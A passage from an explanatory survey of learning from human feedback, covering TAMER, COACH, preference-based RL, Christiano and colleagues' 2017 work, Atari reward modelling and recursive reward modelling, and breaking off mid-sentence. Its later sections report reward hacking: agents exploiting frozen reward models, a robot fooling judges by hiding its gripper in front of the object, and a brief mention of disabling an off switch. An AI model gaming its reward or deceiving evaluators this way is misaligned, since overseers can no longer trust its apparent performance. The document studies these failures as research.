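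In another test, praise made TAMER unlearn the behaviour being praised. The trainer used many rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach the robot to stay still near the ball, and then taught it to drive forward when it saw the cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer rewarded it once, it drove forward. If TAMER had predicted a rating of 5 for staying and 2 for driving, a single reward of 1 would have lowered the prediction for staying, possibly below 2. In COACH, any positive feedback makes an action more likely.

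This test shows a weakness in treating feedback as a rating to predict. The wider comparison is less conclusive because one of the researchers did all the training and deliberately used techniques that suited COACH.

### Deep COACH

COACH's robot used hand-designed image features. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) replaced COACH's simple policy with a neural network that learned from screen images in Minecraft. As in Deep TAMER, one network first learned to compress the images, and human feedback then trained only a small network on top of it.

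Deep COACH also stores the last few actions before each piece of feedback and learns from them repeatedly. It keeps the probabilities of the actions close together, so that a few signals are enough to change what the agent does. Trainers who see no effect may give up, as Sophie's players did with object rewards.

Two of the researchers trained agents to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block, but it stopped often while patrolling and sometimes permanently forgot what it had learned. The original COACH, using the same compressed images, did poorly at both tasks. The trainers were experts, and they ran five trials of one task and three of the other, so the results show that Deep COACH can work, but not that ordinary users would succeed with it.

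Storing feedback also conflicts with the idea behind COACH. If praise is a comment on the agent's current policy, it can go out of date. A trainer may praise the dog's detour while the dog still walks through the green, and disapprove of the same detour a day later. Deep COACH corrects for changes in how likely the agent is to take an action, but it can't correct for changes in how the trainer would judge that action. It also always takes its most probable action, although the theory requires it to sample actions according to their probabilities. Arumugam and colleagues accepted this because trainers found random mixtures of actions hard to judge.

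### Which interpretation fits which trainer

Ho and colleagues' first experiment suggests that no single interpretation fits everyone. Of the 39 participants, 17 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as Advise assumes. Another 17 rewarded the dog for being in a permitted place, praising it for staying on the path even when it walked away from the house. The other five had no common pattern, and only one of them gave rewards suitable for a dog that maximises total reward.

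An algorithm that takes the second group's praise as approval of the step will learn the wrong behavior. Most of these people mentioned the house when describing the task, so they probably understood it. Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have been teaching in stages, first to stay on the path and then to go to the door. If so, their feedback would change once the dog had learned the first stage. This experiment could not show such a change because every step came from a different dog.

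The trainer's expertise probably matters too. Deep COACH's trainers gave mostly negative feedback at the start, unlike the people who trained Sophie and TAMER, and gave less as the agent improved. They knew how the algorithm worked and may have adapted to it. To separate the effects of expertise and algorithm, researchers would need to have experts and beginners train the same agents.

Feedback that depends on the policy also makes learning harder to analyse, because every improvement in the agent changes the signal it learns from. In his 2026 survey, Bahrpeyma lists feedback among the things that change during training, and describes as unresolved the relationship between how fast a reward adapts and how stable the learner remains. To find out which interpretation suits a particular trainer, a designer could have the agent repeat a correct step long after learning it. Continued praise would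 favour Advise or TAMER, while silence would be consistent with COACH or with a trainer who has stopped watching.

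## Learning from comparisons before deep networks

A trainer's +1 is ambiguous, and TAMER, Advise and COACH each treat it differently. Around 2011, several research groups turned to a simpler kind of feedback, comparisons between behaviours.

### Why not ask for a number

Some outcomes have no natural common scale. In 2009, Zhao, Kosorok and Zeng used reinforcement learning to plan chemotherapy for simulated patients. To combine tumour size, side effects and survival in a single reward function, they chose four thresholds and eight scores, including −60 for a patient's death, and noticed that their results depended strongly on these choices. In *Preference-based reinforcement learning* (2012), Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues call the −60 a "striking though telling example" of an arbitrary reward. They also mention football, where a corner is better than a throw-in and worse than a goal,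 but nobody can say by how much.

People give a lot of feedback without numbers. Chess commentators, for example, mark moves with six symbols, from "??" for a blunder to "!!" for an excellent move. The symbols rank moves but don't show how many more games a better move would win.

A trainer's numerical ratings also drift, as Cobot's designers found. A trainer who has become stricter may rate two runs lower than before but will usually still prefer the same one.

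Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) used comparisons for another reason in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*. They wanted to train swarms of small robots, where the goal concerns the whole group and nobody knows what each robot should do to achieve it. An expert therefore can't write a reward function for one robot or demonstrate its part, but can still judge which of two attempts went better.

A third group, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, wanted judges to compare short clips instead of whole attempts. The three approaches also learn different things:

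| Approach | What the judge compares | What the algorithm learns | How the agent gets its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrour and colleagues | A new run and earlier runs | A utility, meaning a score for a whole run | It searches for a policy whose runs score well |
| Wilson and colleagues | Two short clips with the same starting state | A probability for every possible policy | It follows the most probable policy it has found |
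| Fürnkranz and colleagues | Two runs that begin with different actions | A ranking of the actions in each state | It takes the top-ranked action |

### Scoring a robot's runs

Preference-based policy learning (PPL) repeats four steps. The robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it among the earlier ones, a program fits a utility function to the ranking, and the robot uses this function to find a better behaviour to demonstrate next.

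The robot's policy was a neural network with 121 weights. A utility based directly on these weights would be hard to learn, because a tiny change in one weight can make the robot turn left instead of right at an obstacle and end up somewhere else. Akrour and colleagues therefore described each run by what the robot had sensed and done, so nobody had to define a wall or supply the distance to the target. The robot had eight infrared sensors and two motors. A program grouped similar sensor and motor readings into fewer than 1,000 clusters and recorded the fraction of time that each run spent in each cluster.

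The utility of a run is a weighted sum of these fractions. If the expert prefers run u to run v, the weights w should satisfy

w · u − w · v ≥ 1.

The program searches for the smallest weights that meet these conditions, with a penalty for each violation. This method, a *ranking support vector machine*, serves a similar purpose to the Bradley-Terry formula but does not produce probabilities.

Suppose there are only three clusters: near a wall, on open floor and turning. Run A spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time in them, run B spends 20%, 70% and 10%, and the expert prefers B. If the program allows no violations, the weights are −1.25, 1.25 and 0. Run A then scores −0.375 and run B 0.625. A new run that spends 10%, 80% and 10% of its time in the clusters would score 0.875, so the program predicts that the expert will prefer it to run B.

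A cluster that the robot has never visited has a weight of 0, so visiting it adds nothing to the utility. To encourage exploration, the researchers added a bonus for runs that differed from all earlier ones. They increased the bonus after a success and reduced it after a failure.

They tested PPL in a simulated maze, where a program played the expert and preferred whichever run came closer to the goal or reached it sooner. The robot reached the goal after 39 demonstrations on average, compared with 140 when the simulated expert judged every candidate directly, without a learned utility. In a second task, two robots had to explore an arena while staying close together, and PPL learned about ten times as fast as direct judging. A version that learned the utility from the network's weights did no better in the maze than direct judging, which supports the decision to learn it from descriptions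 of the robot's behaviour instead.

PPL saves only the expert's time. Between demonstrations in the maze, the robot tried about 70 candidate policies without showing them to the expert, or roughly 2,600 runs for 39 demonstrations. These runs are easy in a simulator, but the researchers developed PPL for swarms that are hard to simulate. Each demonstration may also require several comparisons, because the expert has to rank it among the earlier ones.

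### APRIL: choosing what to show next

Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) simplified the expert's task in *APRIL* (Active Preference-learning based Reinforcement Learning). The expert now only says whether the new run is better than the best one so far. Each answer provides at most one bit of information, so the agent also chooses more carefully which run to show.

Many different sets of weights can fit the answers given so far. APRIL takes this uncertainty into account by asking how good the better of the two runs is likely to be once the expert has chosen. This quantity is the *expected utility of selection*:

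EUS = average over plausible weights of max(utility of the new run, utility of the best run so far).

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible and the best run so far scores 5 under both. Candidate A scores 5.5 under both. Candidate B scores 9 under one and 1 under the other. B has a lower average score than A, 5 against 5.5, but its expected utility of selection is (9 + 5) / 2 = 7, whereas A's is 5.5, so APRIL shows B. If the expert prefers B to the best run so far, the agent has a much better run. If not, the agent keeps the old run and has ruled out one set of weights. Showing A wouldn't help distinguish the two sets of weights, because both predict the same answer.

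Averaging over all plausible weights is too slow when there are many clusters. APRIL therefore fits the weights only twice for each candidate run, once assuming the expert prefers the new run and once assuming the expert prefers the old run. It takes the new run's utility from the first fit and the old run's utility from the second, divides each by the minimum objective value of its fit, and adds the results. An answer that is hard to reconcile with earlier ones has a large minimum, so it counts for less.

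The researchers tested APRIL on Mountain Car and on a version of the cancer simulation with 12 monthly treatments. They compared it with inverse reinforcement learning, which has the large advantage of starting with an expert's demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning found an optimal policy in the second round of the cancer task and after about 7 rounds of Mountain Car. APRIL caught up after 15 rounds in both tasks, but a general-purpose optimiser did not catch up in either.

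Fifteen yes-or-no answers are few for policies with 37 and 397 adjustable weights. But these tests don't show how much the choice of questions contributed, because they didn't include a version of APRIL that chose its questions differently. The evidence for choosing questions actively comes from a separate, artificial test, in which the program searched 1,000 random points for one that scored well under a hidden utility. APRIL's rule worked well in that test, though random choice became more competitive as the number of dimensions rose from 10 to 100.

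The simulated expert in the cancer task preferred the treatment with the lower sum of tumour size and toxicity. The program therefore produced its comparisons by putting both measures on a common scale, which learning from comparisons was supposed to make unnecessary.

### A probability for every policy

Wilson and colleagues objected that PPL's expert has to watch runs long enough to show how a policy spends its time. In their method, the expert instead sees two short clips, usually 10 steps each, that start from the same state, and picks the one that looks more like the desired behaviour. The clips lasted 300 steps in a bicycle simulator, but that was only a few seconds of riding.

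The algorithm assumes that the judge has a target policy in mind. It measures the distance between a clip and what that policy would have done from the same starting state by adding up the differences in states and actions at each step. If the expected distances for clips A and B are d(A) and d(B), then

P(the judge prefers A) = Φ((d(B) − d(A)) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, as in Thurstone's model, and σ describes how noisy the judge is. With σ = 1, distances of 2 and 3 give the closer clip a probability of 0.84, whereas distances of 2 and 2.1 give it only 0.54.

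The algorithm doesn't know the target policy, so it starts with a probability distribution over all the policies it can represent and updates it after every answer. Suppose there are only two policies, and they are equally probable. If the judge's answer had a probability of 0.84 under the first policy and 0.54 under the second, the first policy's probability rises to 0.84 / (0.84 + 0.54), or 0.61. If the answer had a probability of only 0.16 under the second policy, the first policy's probability would rise to 0.84. The algorithm therefore learns most from questions on which plausible policies disagree.

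The researchers tried two ways of finding such questions. *Query by disagreement* draws two policies from the current distribution, runs both from the same state, and shows the clips if they differ enough. *Expected belief change* generates many pairs of clips, calculates how much the answer to each would change the distribution on average, and picks the pair with the largest expected change. The second method usually did slightly better but took about ten times as much computation.

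In Mountain Car, it took more than 500 random questions to match the results of 50 chosen by expected belief change. Many random pairs showed nearly identical behaviour, so the answers were little better than guesses. Choosing questions this way also helped a lot in balancing a pole on a cart. It made little difference with the bicycle, where the researchers started every clip close to balance so that good and bad riding were easy to tell apart. It also made little difference with a simulated gymnast, which needed only 25 random questions.

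A program again answered the questions, using a hand-designed target policy to compare clips in the way the algorithm assumed, including the random errors. This is a fair test of the calculations, but it doesn't test the assumption about people. A person may choose a clip because it works better than anything they had imagined, and the algorithm would treat that choice as evidence about a policy the person already had in mind.

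When clips are short, learning also depends on the judge's foresight again, as it did in TAMER. Someone who compares two ten-step clips of Mountain Car has to know that driving away from the goal can be the right way to gain speed.

### Ranking actions, and the cancer simulation

Fürnkranz and colleagues' algorithm, preference-based policy iteration, learns to rank the available actions in each state, rather than learning a utility or a distribution over policies. It starts with a random policy and a sample of states. In each sampled state, it tries two actions and follows the current policy after each. If the runs that start with one action are clearly better, it records a preference for that action over the other in that state. The outcome of each comparison depends on the agent's current policy, as feedback does in COACH.

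Each pair of actions then gets its own classifier, which learns to predict the winner. With four actions there are six pairs, so six classifiers vote, and the votes determine the ranking of the actions. The new policy takes the top-ranked action, and the process repeats.

An older method of policy iteration used a state for training only if one action was clearly better than all the others. The ranking method can also learn that the third-best action beats the fifth. In a pole-balancing task with nine possible actions, the older method could use 27% of the sampled states and the ranking method 78%. In Mountain Car with nine actions, the figures were 15% and 54%. With more actions to choose from, the ranking method also succeeded significantly more often than the older one. The algorithm calculated its comparisons from numerical rewards in both tasks, so ranking can help even when such rewards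 are available.

The cancer simulation was the test without a common scale. Each simulated patient receives one of four doses every month for six months. A high dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and both a large tumour and high toxicity increase the risk of death. The researchers replaced Zhao and colleagues' scores with these rules:

- If the patient survives one treatment but not the other, the first is better.
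- If the patient dies under both, the treatments are incomparable.
- If the patient survives both, one treatment is better only if it is at least as good on both final tumour size and highest toxicity, and better on at least one.

To compare two doses for a patient, the algorithm simulated ten pairs of treatments and recorded a preference only if one dose did better significantly more often. It learned nothing from a pair in which one treatment left a smaller tumour but caused more toxicity.

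The researchers trained the policy on 1,000 simulated patients and tested it on 200 new ones. It had a lower death rate than any of the four fixed doses or a random choice of dose. No random mixture of the fixed doses would have matched it on both tumour size and toxicity. The researchers did not compare it with a policy trained on Zhao and colleagues' reward function, so they showed that an agent can learn without a numerical penalty for death, but not that it learns better that way.

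The method still has to trade tumour size against toxicity, because each patient receives a particular dose. The learned policy caused more toxicity than a constant medium dose and less than random doses. This balance came from the comparisons that happened to have a clear winner. Nobody set it explicitly, so a doctor who disagreed with it would have no number to change.

Comparisons can also form a cycle, with policy A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. No utility function can represent this, because A would have to score higher than itself. A later paper, also titled *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, searches instead for the *Smith set*, the smallest group of policies that each beat every policy outside it. In this example, all three policies are in the set.

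### Dueling bandits

When an agent's choices don't affect later situations, learning from comparisons becomes a *dueling bandits* problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, the agent repeatedly picks one of several options and receives a numerical reward. In the dueling version, it picks two options and learns only which one won. Yue and Joachims, in *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, had search engines in mind, where users' behaviour can show which of two sets of results they prefer but doesn't give a score for either. With no credit assignment problem, the difficulty is deciding how often to try options that may be worse. Researchers measure the loss from these trials as *regret*, based on how strongly users would have preferred the best option to the two they saw. Yue, Broder and colleagues (2009), in *The K-Armed Dueling Bandits Problem*,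 gave an algorithm whose regret is within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum. APRIL aims instead to find a good run, so it can show the expert a terrible one without penalty if the answer helps.

### What held these methods back

The main experiments used programs as judges because a program is available for hundreds of runs and makes the results reproducible. But human judges get bored, change their standards and misunderstand what they see, and earlier work with Cobot and Sophie had shown how much this matters. The experiments therefore could not test the claim that people find comparisons easier than numbers or demonstrations. Even the APRIL paper calls preferences only "allegedly" less demanding for the expert than inverse reinforcement learning. Fürnkranz and colleagues wanted to use the judgments of real chess commentators, but their algorithm generated its own comparisons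 during training and could not yet learn from a fixed collection of games.

Akrour's group moved on to a human judge and a real robot. *On-board Robot Interactive Training*, by Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, describes a person training an e-puck, a small wheeled robot, by stating preferences between its behaviours. The group also knew of Knox's work on human reward, since a poster for *Programming by Feedback* (Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues, 2014) lists it with APRIL and the work of Wilson and colleagues as examples of interactive learning in robotics.

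The tasks were small, and most of the methods needed a simulator. Wilson's algorithm had to simulate clips from many possible policies to interpret a single answer, and Fürnkranz's had to return to the same state repeatedly to try different actions, neither of which a robot can do in a real kitchen.

The way these methods described behaviour was probably the biggest obstacle to harder tasks. Wilson's policies used hand-chosen features and had between 12 and 100 adjustable parameters. PPL and APRIL built their own features, but the number of clusters grows exponentially as the clusters get finer or the sensor data more varied. Ten sensor and motor values were manageable, but the screen images that Deep TAMER later learned from contained thousands of times as many. Recording only the fraction of time spent in each cluster also discards the order of events, so a robot that picks up a cup and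 then washes it could get the same description as one that washes it before picking it up.

A comparison of two long runs also doesn't show which part the expert liked. Akrour and colleagues raised this problem in both papers and suggested learning preferences over fragments of a run. Wilson's method already allowed this by using short clips, but it couldn't learn features from raw images, as the neural reward models of 2017 could.

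## Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences, 2017

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used a neural network to score behaviour, so nobody had to choose features or build clusters by hand. This let them apply learning from comparisons to Atari games and simulated robots with dozens of independent movements. Their Atari agents practised for 50 million steps, and people judged less than 1% of what the agents did. Deep TAMER learned from screen images in the same year, but its trainers had to watch the agent throughout training.

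### Acting, comparing and refitting

The method runs three processes at once:

- The agent acts in a game or simulator, and a standard policy gradient algorithm adjusts its policy. The algorithm uses the reward model's predictions as the reward.
- A program picks pairs of clips from the agent's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person. The person chooses the better clip, declares a tie, or says that the two can't be compared, in which case the program discards the pair.
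- Another program keeps refitting the reward model to the answers.

People took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison. In the Atari games, the first 500 comparisons showed an agent acting at random. After that, the researchers gradually asked for comparisons less often, halving the rate by the time the agent had played 5 million frames. They trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that comparisons of the agent's current behaviour would have enough influence.

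The two clips usually start from different situations, whereas Wilson and colleagues had started both from the same state. A judge might prefer a clip just because the agent in it has more lives left. Judges were therefore told to pick the clip in which better things happen, considering only what they could see in it and ignoring how the agent got there. The feedback thus describes what happens during the clip, and the agent's algorithm works out the later consequences, which TAMER had left to the trainer.

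The instructions also explained what counted as better. For the four-legged robot Ant, people were told to judge first by whether it stood upright, and to break ties by how fast it moved to the right. Most of the experiments therefore tested whether people could pass on a goal the researchers had given them.

### The loss for one pair of clips

The reward model predicts a reward for every step, and the predictions for each clip add up to a total. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between the two totals into P(A), the probability that the judge prefers clip A. P(B) is 1 − P(A).

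The loss for the pair is

−[μ(A) × log P(A) + μ(B) × log P(B)],

where μ is 1 for the clip that the judge chose and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each after a tie. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss over all pairs as small as possible.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The model predicts rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for clip A and 0.1, −0.1 and 0 for clip B, so the totals are 1 and 0, and P(A) is 0.73. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the judge chooses A, 1.31 if the judge chooses B, and 0.81 if the judge declares a tie.

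When the judge chooses A, training raises the prediction for every step of A and lowers it for every step of B, all with the same strength (here 1 − 0.73 = 0.27). The judge's choice doesn't show which moment the judge liked. As with TAMER's key presses, the model can only learn this from many comparisons, and it may still get the timing slightly wrong.

Only the difference between the totals matters, so adding a constant to all the model's predictions would not change P(A). In a task that can end, such a constant could make the agent rush to end it or avoid ever ending it. Christiano and colleagues had removed the endings so that human feedback would be the agent's only guidance, since an episode that stops when the robot falls over gives the agent information about the task. Removing the endings also makes the constant harmless, even for agents with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.995. Knox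 and Stone's far-sighted agents had likewise learned well from human reward once the task continued after each success.

### Allowing for mistakes

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, judges almost never err when one clip is much better. But people sometimes press the wrong key even when the answer is obvious. The researchers therefore assumed that a judge answers at random 10% of the time, which changes the probability that the judge prefers a given clip from P to 0.9P + 0.05.

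Suppose the predicted totals for two clips differ by 10 and the judge picks the clip with the lower total. Without the allowance for mistakes, the loss is 10, and the answer shifts the predictions almost as much as any answer can. With the allowance, the loss is 3 and the shift is less than a thousandth as large, so training treats the answer as a mistake and mostly ignores it.

The allowance covers only errors that are equally likely to favor either clip. If a judge consistently prefers the wrong thing, the model will learn that preference. *B-Pref* (2021), a set of benchmarks for this kind of learning, uses the same formula and acknowledges that leaving out a judge's systematic biases could lead to poor inferences about their preferences.

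### Asking where the models disagree

Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models, each on its own random sample of the comparisons, and averaged their rescaled predictions to get the agent's reward. They also used the models to choose which pairs people would compare, drawing ten times as many pairs as they needed and keeping those for which the models' predictions varied most.

For example, if three models give clip A a 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 probability of being preferred, an answer will show that at least one of them is wrong. If all three give 0.5, the average is the same, but every model rates the clips about equally good, so an answer is likely to improve the models less.

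The idea resembles Wilson's query by disagreement, which had helped a lot in some small tasks, but the evidence here was weaker. Some tasks went better when the researchers replaced the rule with random selection. A follow-up project a year later dropped both the rule and the extra models because they slowed training and did no better than random choice. These results don't show that choosing questions is useless in general, since three models give only a crude measure of uncertainty.

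### Robots, Atari games and a backflip

To measure success, the researchers used tasks that already had a programmed reward and hid it from the agent. They compared human labels with *synthetic* labels, which came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward.

In eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained with 700 synthetic labels came close to the results of training on the true reward. With 1,400 labels, they did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient, except on the Ant task, where they did clearly better. The human judges for Ant followed a rule to prefer robots that stood upright, which helped more than the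 small bonus for standing upright in the programmed reward.

The seven Atari games were harder:

| Games | Synthetic labels compared with the true reward |
|---|---|
| BeamRider, Pong | Equal or close with 3,300 labels |
| Seaquest, Qbert | Close in the end, but slower |
| Space Invaders, Breakout | Large improvement, but never equal |
| Enduro | Hard to learn with either |

In most games, 5,500 human labels worked as well as 5,500 synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 3,300 synthetic labels. The researchers suggest that human labels sometimes did worse because contractors made mistakes, disagreed with each other, and worked uneven hours, so that too many labels covered the same stage of training. In Qbert, the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In *Learning through human feedback*,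 DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) wrote more bluntly that the system "failed to work at all" in games like Qbert and Breakout.

In the racing game Enduro, by contrast, an agent trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward. An agent that drives at random hardly ever overtakes another car, so it rarely discovers what earns points. The synthetic judge rated two clips without points as equal, but people preferred clips in which the car made progress towards overtaking.

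Each result for human labels comes from a single run, so the small differences between human and synthetic labels may be due to chance. The feedback was cheap. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels took five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for the computing.

They then trained three behaviours without a programmed reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. A two-legged one learned to run on one leg from 800, and an Enduro agent learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the backflip also needed about 70 hours of simulated practice. Its researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a backflip, but the result was less elegant.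 These results are the most impressive but also the least controlled, because the researchers gave the feedback themselves and judged the outcome by eye.

### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons to absolute scores because, in their experience, people gave comparisons much more consistently. They report no measurements of this.

The researchers used a program to provide the answers and measured how well a reward model learned from comparisons and from scores. Each score was the exact total reward for a clip, which the model learned to predict. In the robot tasks, comparisons worked much better, even though a score contains more information. The researchers think this is because rewards varied so much in size that the scores were hard to predict. In the Atari games, where they had reduced each reward to little more than its sign, neither comparisons nor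 scores were consistently better. The test therefore supports using comparisons even when the judge makes no mistakes, but it did not measure whether people find them easier.

In the robot tasks, comparing single moments instead of clips would have required far more answers for the same result. Longer clips gave more information per answer but less per frame. Judges needed some time to understand even a short clip, so the researchers chose roughly the shortest length at which judges spent most of their time watching.

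### Adding demonstrations

Comparisons can't help much if the agent never does anything worth choosing. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb ladders and collect keys before scoring much, and a beginner's clips all look equally bad. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) therefore started with recordings of an expert player. The agent first learned to imitate the expert, then improved by learning from comparisons as before. In some runs, the program generated extra comparisons by pairing the expert's clips with the agent's early ones and marking the expert's as better.

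The experiments covered nine games and mostly used synthetic labels. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, comparisons alone led to no progress. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score. But they hurt performance in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly and agents easily did better without imitating the expert.

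Adding comparisons to imitation improved the results in every game except Private Eye, where it made them much worse unless the program also used the demonstrations to generate labels. In Pong and Enduro, the agents played better than humans, which imitation alone cannot achieve.

### Judges who tried to help

Human labels did worse in this project than in the 2017 project. They beat synthetic labels only in BeamRider and were clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Between 5% and 10% of the labels were wrong, but these errors had little effect except in Montezuma's Revenge. Judges caused the larger problem by trying to guide the agent towards good play, although they were instructed to judge only the visible outcome.

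In Montezuma's Revenge, the judges punished deaths, which did not lower the game's score, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The agent sometimes let the ball drop, because the restart gave it an easy hit. The judges also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a promising direction. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same fruitless behaviour to collect the predicted reward. Knox and Stone's positive circuits had trapped agents in much the same way.

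The same kind of help had worked in 2017 for Ant and Enduro, where standing upright and catching up with the next car are almost always useful. Whether hitting a ball or heading for a new room is useful depends on what happens next, which a judge who sees less than two seconds of play can't check. These comparisons also rest on a single run with human labels per game and setting, so the difference between the two projects may partly be luck.

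### Freezing the reward model

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the comparisons at the start of training. The reward model then stayed fixed while the agent improved and reached situations that no judge had seen. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. The agent was maximising a reward model that had captured only part of the goal. Leike, Martic and Legg add that a reward model may overestimate the reward in unfamiliar situations, and so draw the agent towards them.

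Ibarz and colleagues ran a test that rules out the quality of the early labels as the cause. In each game, they froze the reward model from the end of their most successful run with synthetic labels, when it had learned from all 6,800 comparisons, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. A finished reward model should have made learning easier, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose model was still learning. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. The predicted reward kept rising while the real score collapsed.

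In the Future of Life Institute's 2019 interview *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*, Leike describes how an agent exploited its reward model in the game Hero, where the player earns points by shooting spiders. The agent stood close to a spider, began to fire, and turned away so that the shot missed. The reward model predicted a reward when a hit seemed imminent, and because the spider survived, the agent could keep repeating this.

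Ibarz and colleagues trace such loopholes to imprecise timing in the learned reward. The model's totals usually agreed well with the true reward over 1,000 steps but less closely over 25, because the loss gives equal credit to every step of the preferred clip. A reward that comes slightly too early does no harm as long as the hit always follows, but an agent can exploit it by learning to stop before the hit.

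When feedback continued during training, Ibarz and colleagues saw only temporary drops in the score. A judge who sees a clip of the agent exploiting the reward model can prefer almost any other clip, and the next version of the model will predict less reward for the exploit. The researchers conclude that continued feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in Atari games, but most of their evidence comes from synthetic judges, which compare clips by their true score and so can't be fooled.

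Human judges can be fooled. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The judges approved, and the reward model correctly learned to reward what they approved of, so more feedback of the same kind would have made the problem worse. The researchers solved it by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Later work on language models measured how real quality falls when an agent optimises a learned reward too hard.

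### Reward modelling as a programme

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Leike, Krueger and colleagues proposed building on these experiments to solve the "agent alignment problem" of how to create agents that behave as their users intend. Because the reward model is separate from the agent, engineers can replace the agent with a better one without collecting all the feedback again.

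The programme assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. Knox and colleagues had also relied on the second assumption. A yes-or-no question is a counterexample, because judging whether "yes" is correct can be as hard as answering. Leike and colleagues reply that the assumption holds if the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to produce.

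They use the second assumption to argue against relying on TAMER and COACH, whose trainers have to judge individual actions. With a reward model, the user judges only the outcome. They concede that myopic agents may be safer in one respect, because many kinds of harmful behaviour, such as disabling an off switch, benefit the agent only after several steps.

They also list obstacles, including the amount of feedback and the outcomes that an agent must avoid without trying them. They consider agents that exploit errors in the reward model "possibly the greatest weakness" of the approach.

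### Agents that help to judge agents

Some work is hard for people to judge. Rating a novel requires reading it, and few people could rate a computer chip design at all. Leike and colleagues propose *recursive reward modelling*, in which trained agents help the user evaluate the next agent.

Suppose a user wants to train an agent to write fantasy novels. The user first trains simpler agents, with ordinary reward modelling, to summarise a plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. The user then judges the novel-writing agent by their reports instead of reading the whole novel. Once that agent is good enough, it can help to evaluate another agent on a still harder task. This works only if each helper's task is easier than the task it helps to judge, and if the reports cover everything that matters. If no report covers the quality of the dialogue, for example, the agent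 can write terrible dialogue without being penalised.

The main objection is that errors may accumulate. If the summariser overlooks holes in the plot, the user will reward novels with holes, and the novelist will pass on a distorted standard to the agent it helps to judge. Leike and colleagues raise this as an open question and suggest that training might be set up to dampen mistakes, for instance by using several helpers or by training some of them to look for errors. If the errors stay within a limit at every stage, trust in the first agent can be extended to the last, as in a proof by induction.

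Whether the total error stays bounded depends on that condition. Suppose each generation adds one unit of error and inherits half of the previous generation's error. The total then never reaches 2 units. If the inherited error instead grows by a tenth each time, the total is about 16 units after ten generations and keeps rising. The paper includes no experiment showing which case is more realistic.

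Wei Dai raised a different objection in the comments on Vika's *New safety research agenda* (2018), which announced the paper on the AI Alignment Forum. He argued that people's judgment is reliable only in familiar kinds of situations, and that a very capable agent could change the user's surroundings until that judgment fails. An accurate reward model would then reproduce the user's mistaken judgments, as it did with the gripper.

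Leike replied that the problem was obviously important but outside the scope of the paper. The paper focused on aligning one agent with one user because his team thought this was the hardest technical part. Dai objected that if a user's preferences make sense only in familiar situations, it is hard even to define what it would mean for an agent to be aligned with that user in unfamiliar ones.

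## Reward models for language models: summaries and instructions

Between 2019 and 2022, researchers applied learning from comparisons to language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next *token* (a word or part of a word). In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues kept the 2017 method's comparisons, reward model and policy gradient algorithm. Three of the people who wrote the 2017 paper also worked on this one.

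The agent is now the language model. Its state is the text so far, and each new token is an action, but the reward model scores only the finished answer. In effect, the whole answer is one action, after which the model moves on to an unrelated prompt. The discount factor is 1, so the score counts as much for the first token as for the last. Knox and Stone's agents went round in circles at that setting, but a language model gets only one score per answer, so it cannot collect more reward by doing the same. It can still pad its answers if the reward model favours length.

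The Atari agents of 2017 started by playing at random, but a language model has already learned to write fluently from a large collection of text, so the feedback only has to steer it. The reward model starts as a copy of the language model, with a new final layer that produces a score instead of a token.

Other researchers had already used human ratings to train models that write text. In 2018, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler learned from ratings of machine translations. A year later, Böhm and colleagues learned a reward function from ratings of 2,500 summaries of news articles. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that people preferred the resulting summaries to those of a model trained on ROUGE. ROUGE is an automatic score that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

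### The reward and its penalty

Ziegler and colleagues trained their model to maximise

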